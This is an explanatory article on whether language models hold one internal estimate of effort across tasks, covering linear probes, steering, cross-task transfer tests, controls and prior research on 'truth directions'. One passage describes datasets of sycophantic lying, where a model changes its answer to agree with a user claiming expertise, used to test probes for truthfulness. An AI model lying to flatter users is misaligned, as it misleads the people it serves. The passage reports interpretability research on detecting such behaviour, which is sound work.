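# Whether language models carry one internal estimate of effort across tasks

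## What an internal cost signal would be

Language models do very different amounts of work for different requests. A model may answer one question in a sentence and write several thousand words of reasoning for the next, and a model that can run programs or search the web may do so dozens of times before it finishes. Researchers have found that the numbers a model computes internally carry information about how hard a request is and how much work will follow, in some cases before the model has written its first word. They have not settled whether these numbers represent a single estimate of effort that applies to every kind of work or several largely unrelated quantities.

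An internal cost signal is any quantity inside the model that tracks how much work a task will take or is taking. The same model might be asked to solve a problem from a school mathematics competition, fix a program that crashes on certain inputs, or say who won a local election last week, which it can only find out by searching the web. It is an open question whether the quantity that rises for a hard competition problem also rises for a hard bug and for a question that requires a search.

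### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds two things to each vector: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the running total as a shared channel that all the model's components read from and write to. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model uses the hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and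 goes through the layers again to produce the next.

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Each token requires another pass through the layers, so the length of the working accounts for much of the computation in a reply. For the competition problem, the most interesting hidden states are therefore at the end of the request, when the model has processed the whole problem but written nothing. Any information in those states about how much computation the reply will take is a forecast. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, read the hidden states at this point, from the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply.

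To get a reading out of a hidden state, researchers fit a linear probe. They collect hidden states for several hundred problems or more, label each problem with a number (say, how many tokens of reasoning the model went on to write), and look for a weighted sum that reproduces the labels:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a hidden state had only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the fitted weights were w = (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) with b = 1, the prediction would be 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.6. Fitting leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and chooses w and b to bring the predictions as close to the labels as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising its examples. For a yes-or-no label,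 such as whether the model solved the problem, a further function converts the sum into a probability.

The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving h along w raises the prediction. It isn't obvious that something like difficulty should correspond to a straight direction. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers still tend to prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe can compute the property itself from other information, in which case a good score reveals more about the probe than about the model.

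Steering uses a direction to change the model's hidden states instead of reading them. While the model generates its reply, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction r to the hidden state h, giving h + λr, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ reverses the direction. The direction can be the probe's w, or the difference between the average hidden states on two sets of examples, such as problems with long and with short reasoning. If adding the direction makes the model reason longer on the competition problem, the direction has some causal influence on reasoning length.

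Steering provides evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour. A rise in the probe's own reading is not evidence, because in the toy example adding 2w to h raises the prediction by 0.42 as a matter of arithmetic, whatever the model does next.

### How researchers score a probe

Two measures recur throughout this literature, and both concern order.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Suppose a probe predicts 10, 20 and 30 units of work for the web question, the bug report and the competition problem, and the model then writes 200, 900 and 15,000 tokens. The orders agree, so the correlation is 1. If the bug report had taken more tokens than the competition problem, the correlation would be 0.5.

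AUROC applies when the label is yes or no. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two problems the model solved, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it failed. The solved problem has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Neither measure depends on the size of the predictions. The constant b, for instance, shifts every prediction equally, so it never changes a ranking. A probe could therefore rank a hundred bug reports correctly and still be wrong about every one by a factor of ten. Its predictions would be good enough to pick out the hardest tenth, but not to draw up a budget.

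### What "cost" could mean

Researchers have gone looking for at least seven different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Human difficulty: how hard a problem is for people, estimated from who solved it.
- Expected success: the probability that a given model, under given settings, solves the problem.
- Reasoning length: the number of tokens the model writes before its final answer.
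- Remaining work: how much of the reasoning or the task is still to come at a given moment.
- Tool need: whether the model must call an external tool, such as a search engine, to solve the task correctly.
- Effort actually spent: how much work the model did on the task, whatever anyone forecast.
- Cost weighed against benefit: whether further work is worth its price, for example p − kc, where p is the chance of success, c the cost, and k how much the cost matters.

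Reasoning length is partly random. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) points out that it can vary substantially even when the same model tackles the same problem twice. A hidden state at the end of the request can't contain the outcome of later random choices, so at best it could support a forecast of an average or a range.

Remaining work is easy to confuse with work already done. A model halfway through fixing the bug might keep a running count of the tokens it has generated but have no estimate of how many remain. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, separates the two by probing for the length to come at the first generated token and for the length so far at the last.

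Effort spent can also be measured in more than one way. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) counts the tokens a model writes, which requires no access to its internals, whereas *HyperLens* (2026) derives its measure from the trajectory of the model's confidence. Researchers have so far mostly applied the rule p − kc outside the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a rule of this form in a separate program that decides which of several models should take a question. This does not show whether any model makes such a trade-off internally.

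On the three example tasks the quantities come apart quickly. The entries below are invented, but a capable model could plausibly produce them.

| | Competition problem | Bug report | Web question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | High | Moderate | Low |
| Model's chance of success | Near certain | About even | High with a search, poor without |
| Reasoning before the answer | Long | Moderate, spread over many steps | Short |
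| Need for a tool | None | Running the tests | Searching the web |

The competition problem is hard for people but easy for the model. Its solution is long but certain to be correct. Of the three tasks, it ranks first in difficulty for people and last in need for a tool, while the bug report ranks first in risk of failure. No single number could reproduce all these orderings. An answer can also be short and wrong, as when a model is asked for an obscure date without access to a search engine.

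In ordinary collections of problems, though, these quantities tend to be correlated. Problems that most students get wrong often take longer to work through, and models fail on them more often too. A probe fitted to human difficulty will therefore also pick up some reasoning length and some chance of failure, and we can't tell from its score alone which of these the hidden state carries. Problems on which the quantities diverge are more informative. For example, adding up two hundred invoice lines is long but easy, so a signal for length should be high and a signal for human difficulty should be low.

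Tools add the problem of comparing different kinds of cost. The maths problem uses only tokens. The bug report uses tokens and also takes time to run a test suite, and the web question involves a search fee and a wait. A single cost estimate for all three would need some way to weigh tokens, time and money against each other, and training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no obvious reason to develop one.

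### Decoding, use and sharing

"The model has an internal estimate of cost" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the information. If a probe can predict the length of the coming reasoning from the hidden state at the last token of the competition problem, that hidden state contains the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives the standard warning that probing shows whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Hidden states contain much that later layers may never use. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing and properties that merely correlate with the one the researcher had in mind.

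A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to help determine how long it reasons, when it stops or whether it starts a search. Testing this requires an intervention. Researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to the hidden state, or delete the direction by replacing h with h − (h · w / |w|²) w, which leaves nothing for that probe to read, and then see whether behaviour changes. However, an added vector may disturb several things at once, and if behaviour survives the deletion, the model may store the same information elsewhere. Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that a representation can affect behaviour even though the probes researchers tried on it could not decode it.

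The third claim is that the same internal quantity serves every task. Showing that the first two claims hold in each task separately does not establish this. A model might have one quantity that governs how long it works on competition problems and an unrelated one that governs how many files it opens while hunting a bug. Researchers could decode both, steer with both and call both a "difficulty direction", even though the model had no general estimate of effort. It is also possible that one direction can be decoded in every task but does not affect the model's behavior in any of them.

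### Four hypotheses

To compare the possibilities, imagine fitting a separate probe for each kind of task and splitting its weights into a part u that all the tasks have in common and a part v that belongs to the one task:

w(task) = u + v(task)

If the model has one shared estimate of effort, the v parts are close to zero. A probe fitted on competition problems would then recover the estimate for the bug report and the web question about as well as probes fitted on those kinds of tasks.

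If the model instead has several task-specific estimates, u is close to zero. The maths probe would do no better than guessing on bug reports, however accurate it was on maths.

The signal could also be partly shared and partly task-specific. In that case, the maths probe would do better than chance on bug reports but worse than a probe fitted on them. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly examines whether a model that receives the same maths problem in two languages forms one representation of its difficulty or two.

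The fourth possibility is that models have no internal estimate of effort, and researchers mistake surface cues for one. Long bug reports may tend to describe messy bugs, and the word "latest" tends to appear in questions that need a search. A probe can score well by picking up such features of the text, which every language model represents anyway. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a task called Parity, in which the length of the reasoning is typically proportional to the length of the input, so a probe for one also predicts the other. People judge difficulty from surface cues too, and a model might do the same and then act on the result. A probe reading that changes when the required effort changes but the wording hardly does would count against this hypothesis. For example, altering one number in a competition problem can turn a routine exercise into a very hard one.

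The split into u and v is an idealisation. The entries of a hidden state carry overlapping information, so two very different sets of weights can be used to read the same quantity, and comparing the weights alone gives little evidence of whether they do. Researchers therefore rely mainly on the transfer test, in which they fit a probe on one task and score it unchanged on another. This test can also mislead when the same surface cue appears in both tasks.

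### What hangs on the answer

Much of the interest in such a signal is commercial. An operator who could read the cost of a request in advance could send easy requests to a cheaper model and forecast the bill for a batch of work. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also proposes using the signal to catch overthinking before it starts. If the signal predicts thousands of tokens for a trivial question, the operator can intervene.

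An internal signal is also of scientific interest. Lugoloobi and Russell observe that language models do badly when asked directly how difficult a problem is. Reading the model's internal state might give a better assessment than its written answer.

All of these uses get much easier if the signal is shared across tasks. Competition problems are easy to label because a program can check the answers in bulk, while labeling a long coding job requires the model to do the whole job, perhaps several times. With one shared estimate, a probe fitted on competition problems would also work on coding jobs. Otherwise, every new kind of work needs its own labels and its own probe, and an operator who skips that step for bug reports gets readings that look like forecasts but are close to noise.

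## What would show that one signal serves many tasks

Researchers have six ways to test whether a probe fitted on one kind of task gives useful readings on another, and all six can mislead. Much of what they know about the weaknesses of these tests comes from work on truth rather than effort. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a language model has one internal direction that separates true from false in every kind of task.

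### The six tests

The simplest test is to fit a probe on task A and score it on task B. The score needs to be compared with chance and with the score of a probe fitted on B itself. An AUROC of 0.65 for a maths probe on bug reports is poor transfer if a probe fitted on bug reports reaches 0.95, but nearly complete transfer if that probe reaches only 0.67. A good score may still come from a surface cue that both tasks share, and a bad one shows only that this particular probe doesn't carry over, since another probe might.

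A full train-by-test matrix shows how well a probe trained on each task performs on every task. With seven tasks it has 49 cells, and the seven on the diagonal give each probe's score on the task it was trained on. If the model had a single estimate of effort, the other 42 scores would be about as high. The matrix also reveals groups of tasks that transfer among themselves, and pairs where transfer works in only one direction. Its cells are not independent, because each task fills a whole row and column, so a significance test that assumes independence exaggerates the evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which has a matrix of 25 tasks, instead shuffles the tasks' type labels 100,000 times and counts how often the shuffled labels give as large a gap between same-type and different-type transfer as the real ones.

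Researchers can also compare the probes' weights directly, through the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The cosine between two probe directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, though the directions are still far from identical. Noise in the fitting also lowers the cosine, so two probes fitted on separate halves of the data from one task will not reach 1. The cosine between those two probes is the fair ceiling for a comparison between tasks.

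A researcher trains a pooled probe by fitting one set of weights to problems from all the tasks together, then tests it on new problems from each task. If the probe succeeds, a single direction predicts effort in every task in the pool. That direction may still combine separate parts, with one that works in maths and another that works in code.

The leave-one-task-out test rules out this possibility for the omitted task, because no piece could have been fitted to that task. It gives the best evidence for a shared signal of any test that only reads hidden states, provided the omitted task really differs from the rest. Leaving out one set of algebra problems while keeping another in the pool tests very little.

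Finally, a researcher can steer one task with another task's direction, for example by adding the maths direction while the model works on a bug report. If the model then opens more files and runs more tests, and the increase is about as large as with the bug reports' own direction, some shared mechanism affects behaviour in both tasks. That mechanism need not be an estimate of effort, since a vector that only makes the end-of-reasoning marker less likely would lengthen the reasoning in every task without encoding any forecast.

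### A worked example

A small calculation shows how badly the first few tests can go wrong. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, and the true effort c varies between problems with variance 1. Coordinate 1 equals c plus noise of variance 1 in every task, so it is a noisy shared signal. Coordinate 2 equals c plus noise of variance 0.25 in task A, and coordinate 3 does the same in task B. Outside its own task, each of these two coordinates is pure noise of variance 1.25.

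The best linear probe weights each informative coordinate by one over its noise variance, which gives (1, 4, 0) for task A and (1, 0, 4) for task B. On task A, the task A probe reads 5c plus noise of variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so its ordinary correlation with c is 5/√30 = 0.91. On task B, coordinate 2 is only noise, so the same probe reads c plus noise of variance 1 + 16 × 1.25 = 21, and the correlation drops to 1/√22 = 0.21. The cosine between the two probes is 1/17, or 0.06.

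Coordinate 1 alone scores 0.71 in both tasks, even though those three numbers make the tasks' signals look separate. The fits gave it little weight because each task had a cleaner signal of its own.

| Probe | Weights | Task A | Task B | Unseen third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A | (1, 4, 0) | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fitted on B | (1, 0, 4) | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Coordinate 1 alone | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
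| Pooled on A and B | (3, 2, 2) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Sum of the A and B probes | (1, 2, 2) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Pooled, coordinate 1 removed | (0, 1, 1) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |

A probe trained on a pool of equal numbers of problems from A and B scores 0.79 on each, and 0.57 on a third task that was not in its training data, so a shared signal can exist even when transfer fails. However, success on the pooled tasks does not prove that the signal is shared. If we delete coordinate 1, nothing shared remains, but the pooled probe still scores 0.63 on both A and B by adding the two local signals together. The lack of a shared signal shows only on the third task, where the correlation is exactly 0.

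The number of tasks in the pool matters a great deal. With ten tasks built in the same way, each with its own local coordinate, the pooled probe would score 0.69 on an unseen task, almost as well as coordinate 1 alone. Each local signal then helps in only a tenth of the data and is noise in the rest, so the fit relies on the shared coordinate.

Cross-task steering has the same dilution problem. Adding the vector (1, 4, 0) in task B mostly changes coordinate 2, which the model doesn't use in that task. Only about a quarter of the vector's length lies along coordinate 1, the shared coordinate, so the effect may well be weak even if the model uses coordinate 1 in every task.

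### Rankings and absolute amounts

Correlation and AUROC don't measure whether predictions are the right size, so a probe trained on maths can do well at ranking bug reports by effort and still get the amount of effort wrong for every one. Such errors are likely when the task changes, because the average hidden state shifts by some vector m. This shifts the average prediction by w · m, where w is the probe's weight vector.

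Such shifts are large in practice. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) plotted a model's hidden states for seven sets of questions, and most of the sets formed their own clusters. The hidden states differed more between tasks than between right and wrong answers.

They also measured how this affects a fixed threshold, which is an absolute amount. They fitted probes for answer correctness on six of the sets and applied them to the seventh with the default threshold. The probes classified 34% of the wrong answers as correct on average, and 69% at the 80th percentile. A conservative recalibration reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then classified only 24% of the correct answers as correct, compared with 52% before. Some of these errors come from bad ranking rather than a misplaced threshold, but the figures don't separate the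 two.

A study of effort should therefore report the ranking score, the error in the raw amounts, and the error after refitting only the constant b and one scale factor on a few examples from the new task. If the error after refitting is small, the tasks share a direction and differ only in offset and scale. Even then, the probe would need that refit to sort a mixed queue of maths problems and bug reports, because an offset between the tasks could put every bug report ahead of every maths problem.

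### Controls

Surface baselines need the same test as the probe. If the maths probe reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on bug reports, a researcher should also fit one predictor on the length of the maths problems and another on their word counts, then score both on bug reports. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which examines whether hidden states contain information about tokens the model has yet to write, compares its probes with a unigram model that uses only the overall frequency of each token. On general text, the probes for the eighth token ahead were indistinguishable from this baseline at every layer of three models.

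A stricter method removes surface information from the hidden states before fitting the probe. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) does this for planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals. It removes whatever part of the hidden states a linear formula can predict from features of the PDDL text, then fits the difficulty probe on the rest. This is a demanding test, but a probe may fail it because the method also removed real signal. A problem can be long for the same reason that it is hard, so removing information about length can also remove information about difficulty.

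Task identity is the most misleading confound in pooled data. Suppose a pooled set has equal numbers of web questions, which all take under 500 tokens, and maths problems, which all take over 2,000. A probe that detected only the task, and ordered the problems within each task at random, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the token counts. The remedy is to compute scores within each task and to run a baseline whose only input is the task's name, as the planning study does for its eight tasks under a leave-one-task-out design.

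Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the effort labels among the problems, refits the probe and scores it on held-out data, where it should do no better than chance. A fair shuffled run also has to repeat the choices made in the original analysis. For example, the planning study picks the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which makes the probe look somewhat more accurate than it is, so the shuffled run needs the same search over layers.

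Matching is harder. If the hard problems are mostly number theory and the easy ones mostly arithmetic, a probe can detect the topic instead of the difficulty. It may even transfer to programming, since exercises about prime numbers also tend to be hard. The comparison within each task should hold the topic fixed while the effort required varies. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give an example of a bad comparison in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They first averaged the difference between hidden states for a question with its correct answer and for the same question with no answer. This direction was very consistent from question to question, but using it to choose answers in a multiple-choice science test gave only 26% to 35% accuracy on three small models, worse than ranking the options by the model's own probabilities (35% to 44%). The direction mostly encoded the presence of an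 answer. Subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 45% to 67%.

The fitting and test data also need to share a format, or a failure will look more meaningful than it is. When Armstrong and colleagues used the same kind of direction to choose among free-form answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, although always choosing the best answer would have raised it by 10.7. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between short answers in the fitting data and full sentences in the test. This problem will be much worse in agent tasks, where a prompt might end with a question, an error message or a page of search results.

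The usual control for steering is to add a random vector of the same length. If that lengthens the reasoning just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model. But this control is lenient, because hidden states vary little along most random directions. A direction fitted to an unrelated but prominent property of the text is a better test, as early work on truth showed.

### The precedent: is there one direction for truth?

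*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues for a general truth direction using simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

The comparisons had to include both "larger than" and "smaller than" because, in the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the two kinds separated along opposite directions. A probe fitted on one kind would label the other kind's true statements false and its false statements true. Marks and Tegmark explain such reversals by features that go along with truth in one dataset and against it in another. For example, a statement linking the closely associated words "Paris" and "France" is likely to be true, unless it contains the word "not".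 Text length could easily have the same effect on a probe for effort. Longer maths problems tend to be harder, while a long bug report may make a fault easier to fix because it lists the steps that reproduce it.

One study tested steering across tasks by adding a direction fitted on number comparisons while the model judged Spanish statements. A score of 0 means the direction had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the number-comparison direction scored 0.66, and 1.03 for the reverse change from true to false. A control direction, fitted on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings, scored 0.68 and 0.27. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the number-comparison direction scored 0.26 and 0.53, while the control scored 0.70 and 0.54. The control results make the cross-task steering much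 weaker evidence of a shared signal than it would otherwise seem. The control may work on the Spanish statements because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in them (r = 0.95).

The fitting method also made a large difference. In the smaller model, a direction from city statements scored 0.77 and 0.90 when computed as the difference between two averages, but 0.13 and 0.19 when fitted by logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no labels. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A weak result from cross-task steering may therefore reflect the fitting method rather than the model.

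#### Doubts in 2024

Results were more mixed on more realistic data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe on one popular set of questions. It was 82% accurate on that set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where chance was 50%. They then fitted probes on 41 datasets at once and tested them on the same eight, which belonged to three kinds of task absent from the pool. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% from asking the model directly whether the answer was correct and 79% from a regression probe that had also seen training data from the test sets. Adding more kinds of task improved accuracy, but using 800 examples per dataset instead of ten made little difference. This result fits a partly shared signal and matches how the worked example behaves when the pool grows from two tasks to ten.

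*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that models have several "skill-specific" representations of truthfulness. The researchers trained probes on each of ten datasets, ranging from trivia and mathematics to the sentiment of film reviews, to predict whether the model's answer was right, and tested them on all ten. Most scores were above 0.5, which suggested general transfer. But most of the advantage disappeared when they subtracted the score of a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. The remaining advantage was concentrated among tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

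The subtraction is a good control, but it doesn't quite test whether a signal is general, since a general confidence signal could also show up in the output probabilities. Their scoring was also generous in counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. No cell can then fall below 0.5, and noise alone pushes the average above it. This rule would be a mistake for effort, since a forecast that ranks the jobs needing the least effort as needing the most is not a success.

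#### Near-orthogonal directions

In 2025 Azizian and colleagues used the geometry of probes to argue against a general direction. They used seven datasets, covering factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and mainly one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7, and these did transfer between the two sets. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few entries of the hidden state as possible, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of those entries.

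They anticipated the objection that a general direction might exist even if probes fitted on single tasks miss it. Probes fitted on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than that task's own probe. A more complex probe, with sixteen small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better. They also could not rebuild a good probe for the missing task as a weighted sum of the other six probes. A probe fitted on all seven tasks together performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, which they took as confirmation that the directions barely overlap.

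The worked example shows that some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Its two separate probes have a cosine of only 0.06 even though they share a coordinate, and the rebuilding test would fail there too, because no weighted sum of (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4) equals (1, 0, 0). The sum of the two probes scores 0.75 on the tasks it came from, close to the pooled probe's 0.79, and the gap is obvious only on the unseen task (0.29 against 0.57). The leave-one-task-out result is the strongest evidence, but a drop relative to the task's own probe doesn't rule out a partly shared signal, only a fully shared one.

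Comparing two tasks at a single layer may also miss a signal that they share at different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning tasks, and that instructing the model to judge correctness changes how well these directions generalise. Azizian and colleagues repeated their analysis at an earlier layer, with similar results, but they always compared both tasks at the same layer.

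#### General and specific directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps were partly right. They built datasets for five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two types of lying. In the first type of lying, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, a prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement violates the request. In tests mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among the five types of truth but almost completely failed on the two types of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

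That pooled success, on its own, could be the patchwork from the last row of the table. Probes fitted on four of the truth types scored only 0.62 on the flattering lies, so they found a direction that covers those lies only when the lies were in the probes' training data. The sharing also depended on the model's own training, since the same transfer reached 0.74 in the base version, before the model had learned to act as an assistant.

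After fitting a pooled probe, they deleted its direction from all the hidden states and fitted another, repeating this until they had five orthogonal directions. The first direction was at least 85% accurate in every domain. They then removed these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and fitted a separate probe for each domain on what was left. Each new probe was accurate in its own domain and near chance in the others. So the model had some information about truth that worked broadly and some that worked in only one domain, and an ordinary single-domain probe mixes the two. A related experiment, which erased everything a linear probe could use for one type of truth, revealed directions that only a few domains shared.

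Ying and colleagues also replaced the ordinary cosine with one that takes account of how hidden states actually vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together. Weighting by Σ means that directions along which the hidden states hardly vary count for little. This adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close match is less surprising because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. In the worked example, this correlation is 0.23 on task B, and multiplying it by the home score of 0.91 gives exactly the transfer score of 0.21. The adjusted cosine is a much better measure than the raw angle, but it is nearly equivalent to the transfer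 test and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Armstrong and colleagues still used the raw angle to compare directions fitted on school science questions, high-school biology questions and questions that invite popular misconceptions, in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and in Llama 3.1 8B none exceeded 0.10. Transfer was also limited in some cases. In the three smallest models, the science direction improved accuracy on the misconception questions by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction fitted on those questions. But in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the science direction improved biology accuracy by 20 points even though its cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16. The biology direction itself did not improve biology accuracy, which they attribute to the small and noisy set of biology questions used for fitting. If they are right, noise probably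 explains some of the near-orthogonality too.

Reading and steering gave different results in the last of Ying and colleagues' experiments. On 1,024 factual questions, they added either a general or a domain-specific direction inside Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised the odds by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and a test made up of factual questions favours directions fitted on facts. The results suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

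## How hard a problem is for people

Human difficulty is the easiest candidate quantity to label, because thousands of people have already attempted the problems and competition organisers publish how many succeeded. It is also a property of the problem rather than the model, so a probe may predict it well from surface cues alone.

### From competition results to a difficulty score

The share of people who solve a problem depends on who attempted it. Item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare questions and candidates, separates the two. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each person an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b on the same scale:

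P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 88% if their ability is 2 points above the difficulty and 12% if it is 2 points below.

Suppose 27% of entrants solve a problem in a school contest where typical ability is 0, and 50% solve a problem in an elite contest where typical ability is 3. Rearranging the formula gives b = θ − ln(P / (1 − P)), so the school problem has a difficulty of about 1 and the elite problem a difficulty of 3. The elite problem is harder even though a larger share of its entrants solved it.

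Only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Comparing problems from different contests therefore depends on an estimate of how much abler one set of entrants is than the other. The formula also gives each problem a single difficulty, so it can't represent a problem that is easy for people who are strong at geometry but hard for people who are strong at algebra.

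Most probing work on human difficulty uses labels from *Easy2Hard-Bench*, by Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024). For mathematics, they took published success rates from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and two harder contests, and fitted the formula above with an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For programming, they used data from Codeforces, a contest website, and a chess rating system that treats each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they had no human results, so they fitted the difficulties to the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They scaled all the scores to between 0 and 1. A question about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds scores 0.13, and one about how many distinct integers can fit in a constrained 16-by-16 table scores 0.78.

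### Sixty models and three sets of problems

Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to these scores in 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 500 problems from each set. For every layer and every token position after the problem text, they fitted a probe on 400 problems and tested it on the other 100, rotating through five such splits. For each model, they reported the combination of layer and position with the highest Spearman correlation.

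| Problems | Source of the labels | Highest score of any model | Lowest score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics | People | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Codeforces programming | People | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K word problems | Other language models | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The best probes mostly came from middle layers and the last token before the reply. Probes worked slightly better on larger models. In the trend that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted, multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the gap between the probe's correlation and a perfect one by about 10% on AMC, 14% on Codeforces and less than 5% on GSM8K.

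The lowest AMC score came from a model with half a billion parameters. A model that small probably can't solve most of these problems, yet its probe ranked them almost as well as the probe from a 70-billion-parameter model. This suggests that much of the ranking can come from recognising the type of problem, without estimating the work involved.

The contest a problem comes from may be one such cue. In the examples that Ding and colleagues print, difficulty rises with the prestige of the contest, from 0.13 and 0.26 for two AMC problems to 0.59 and 0.78 for two from a university-run tournament. Suppose the problems fell into three tiers of equal size that did not overlap in difficulty. A probe that recognised only the tier, and ordered the problems within each tier at random, would have a correlation of 1 − 1/3² = 0.89. Real contests do overlap, so this exaggerates the effect, but a score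 of 0.88 does little to rule out a probe that relies largely on recognising the contest. Lugoloobi and Russell did not score their probes within single contests or compare them with a surface baseline.

They attribute the lower GSM8K score to the labels, and argue that models represent what people find hard better than what other models find hard. But the problems differ too. GSM8K contains only school word problems, so their difficulty may vary less than in AMC, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even when the probe is no worse. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations with a fixed amount of noise, a probe that scores 0.88 on AMC would score 0.58 on a set whose difficulty varied about 38% as much. The GSM8K labels may also be similar to human ones. Ding and colleagues asked 50 people to judge which of two problems was harder, and report that the model-based GSM8K ratings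 agreed well with the majority's choices.

A fair comparison would apply both kinds of label to the same problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues came close in 2026, scoring 0.83 to 0.87 when reading human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 when reading the model's own success on the same questions. That result supports a real difference between human difficulty and success, but it used a single model's success rather than the average result of thousands of other models.

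These results don't show whether maths and programming share a signal, because Lugoloobi and Russell scored each probe only on problems from the dataset it was fitted on. They describe Codeforces as an out-of-domain baseline, but they fitted new probes to it. They did not report how well an AMC probe ranks Codeforces problems, or the reverse, although they had the hidden states from dozens of models needed to test this.

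### Steering a small model towards "easy"

They used the AMC direction to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, while it worked through MATH500, a different and standard set of 500 competition problems. The steering strength ranged from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard").

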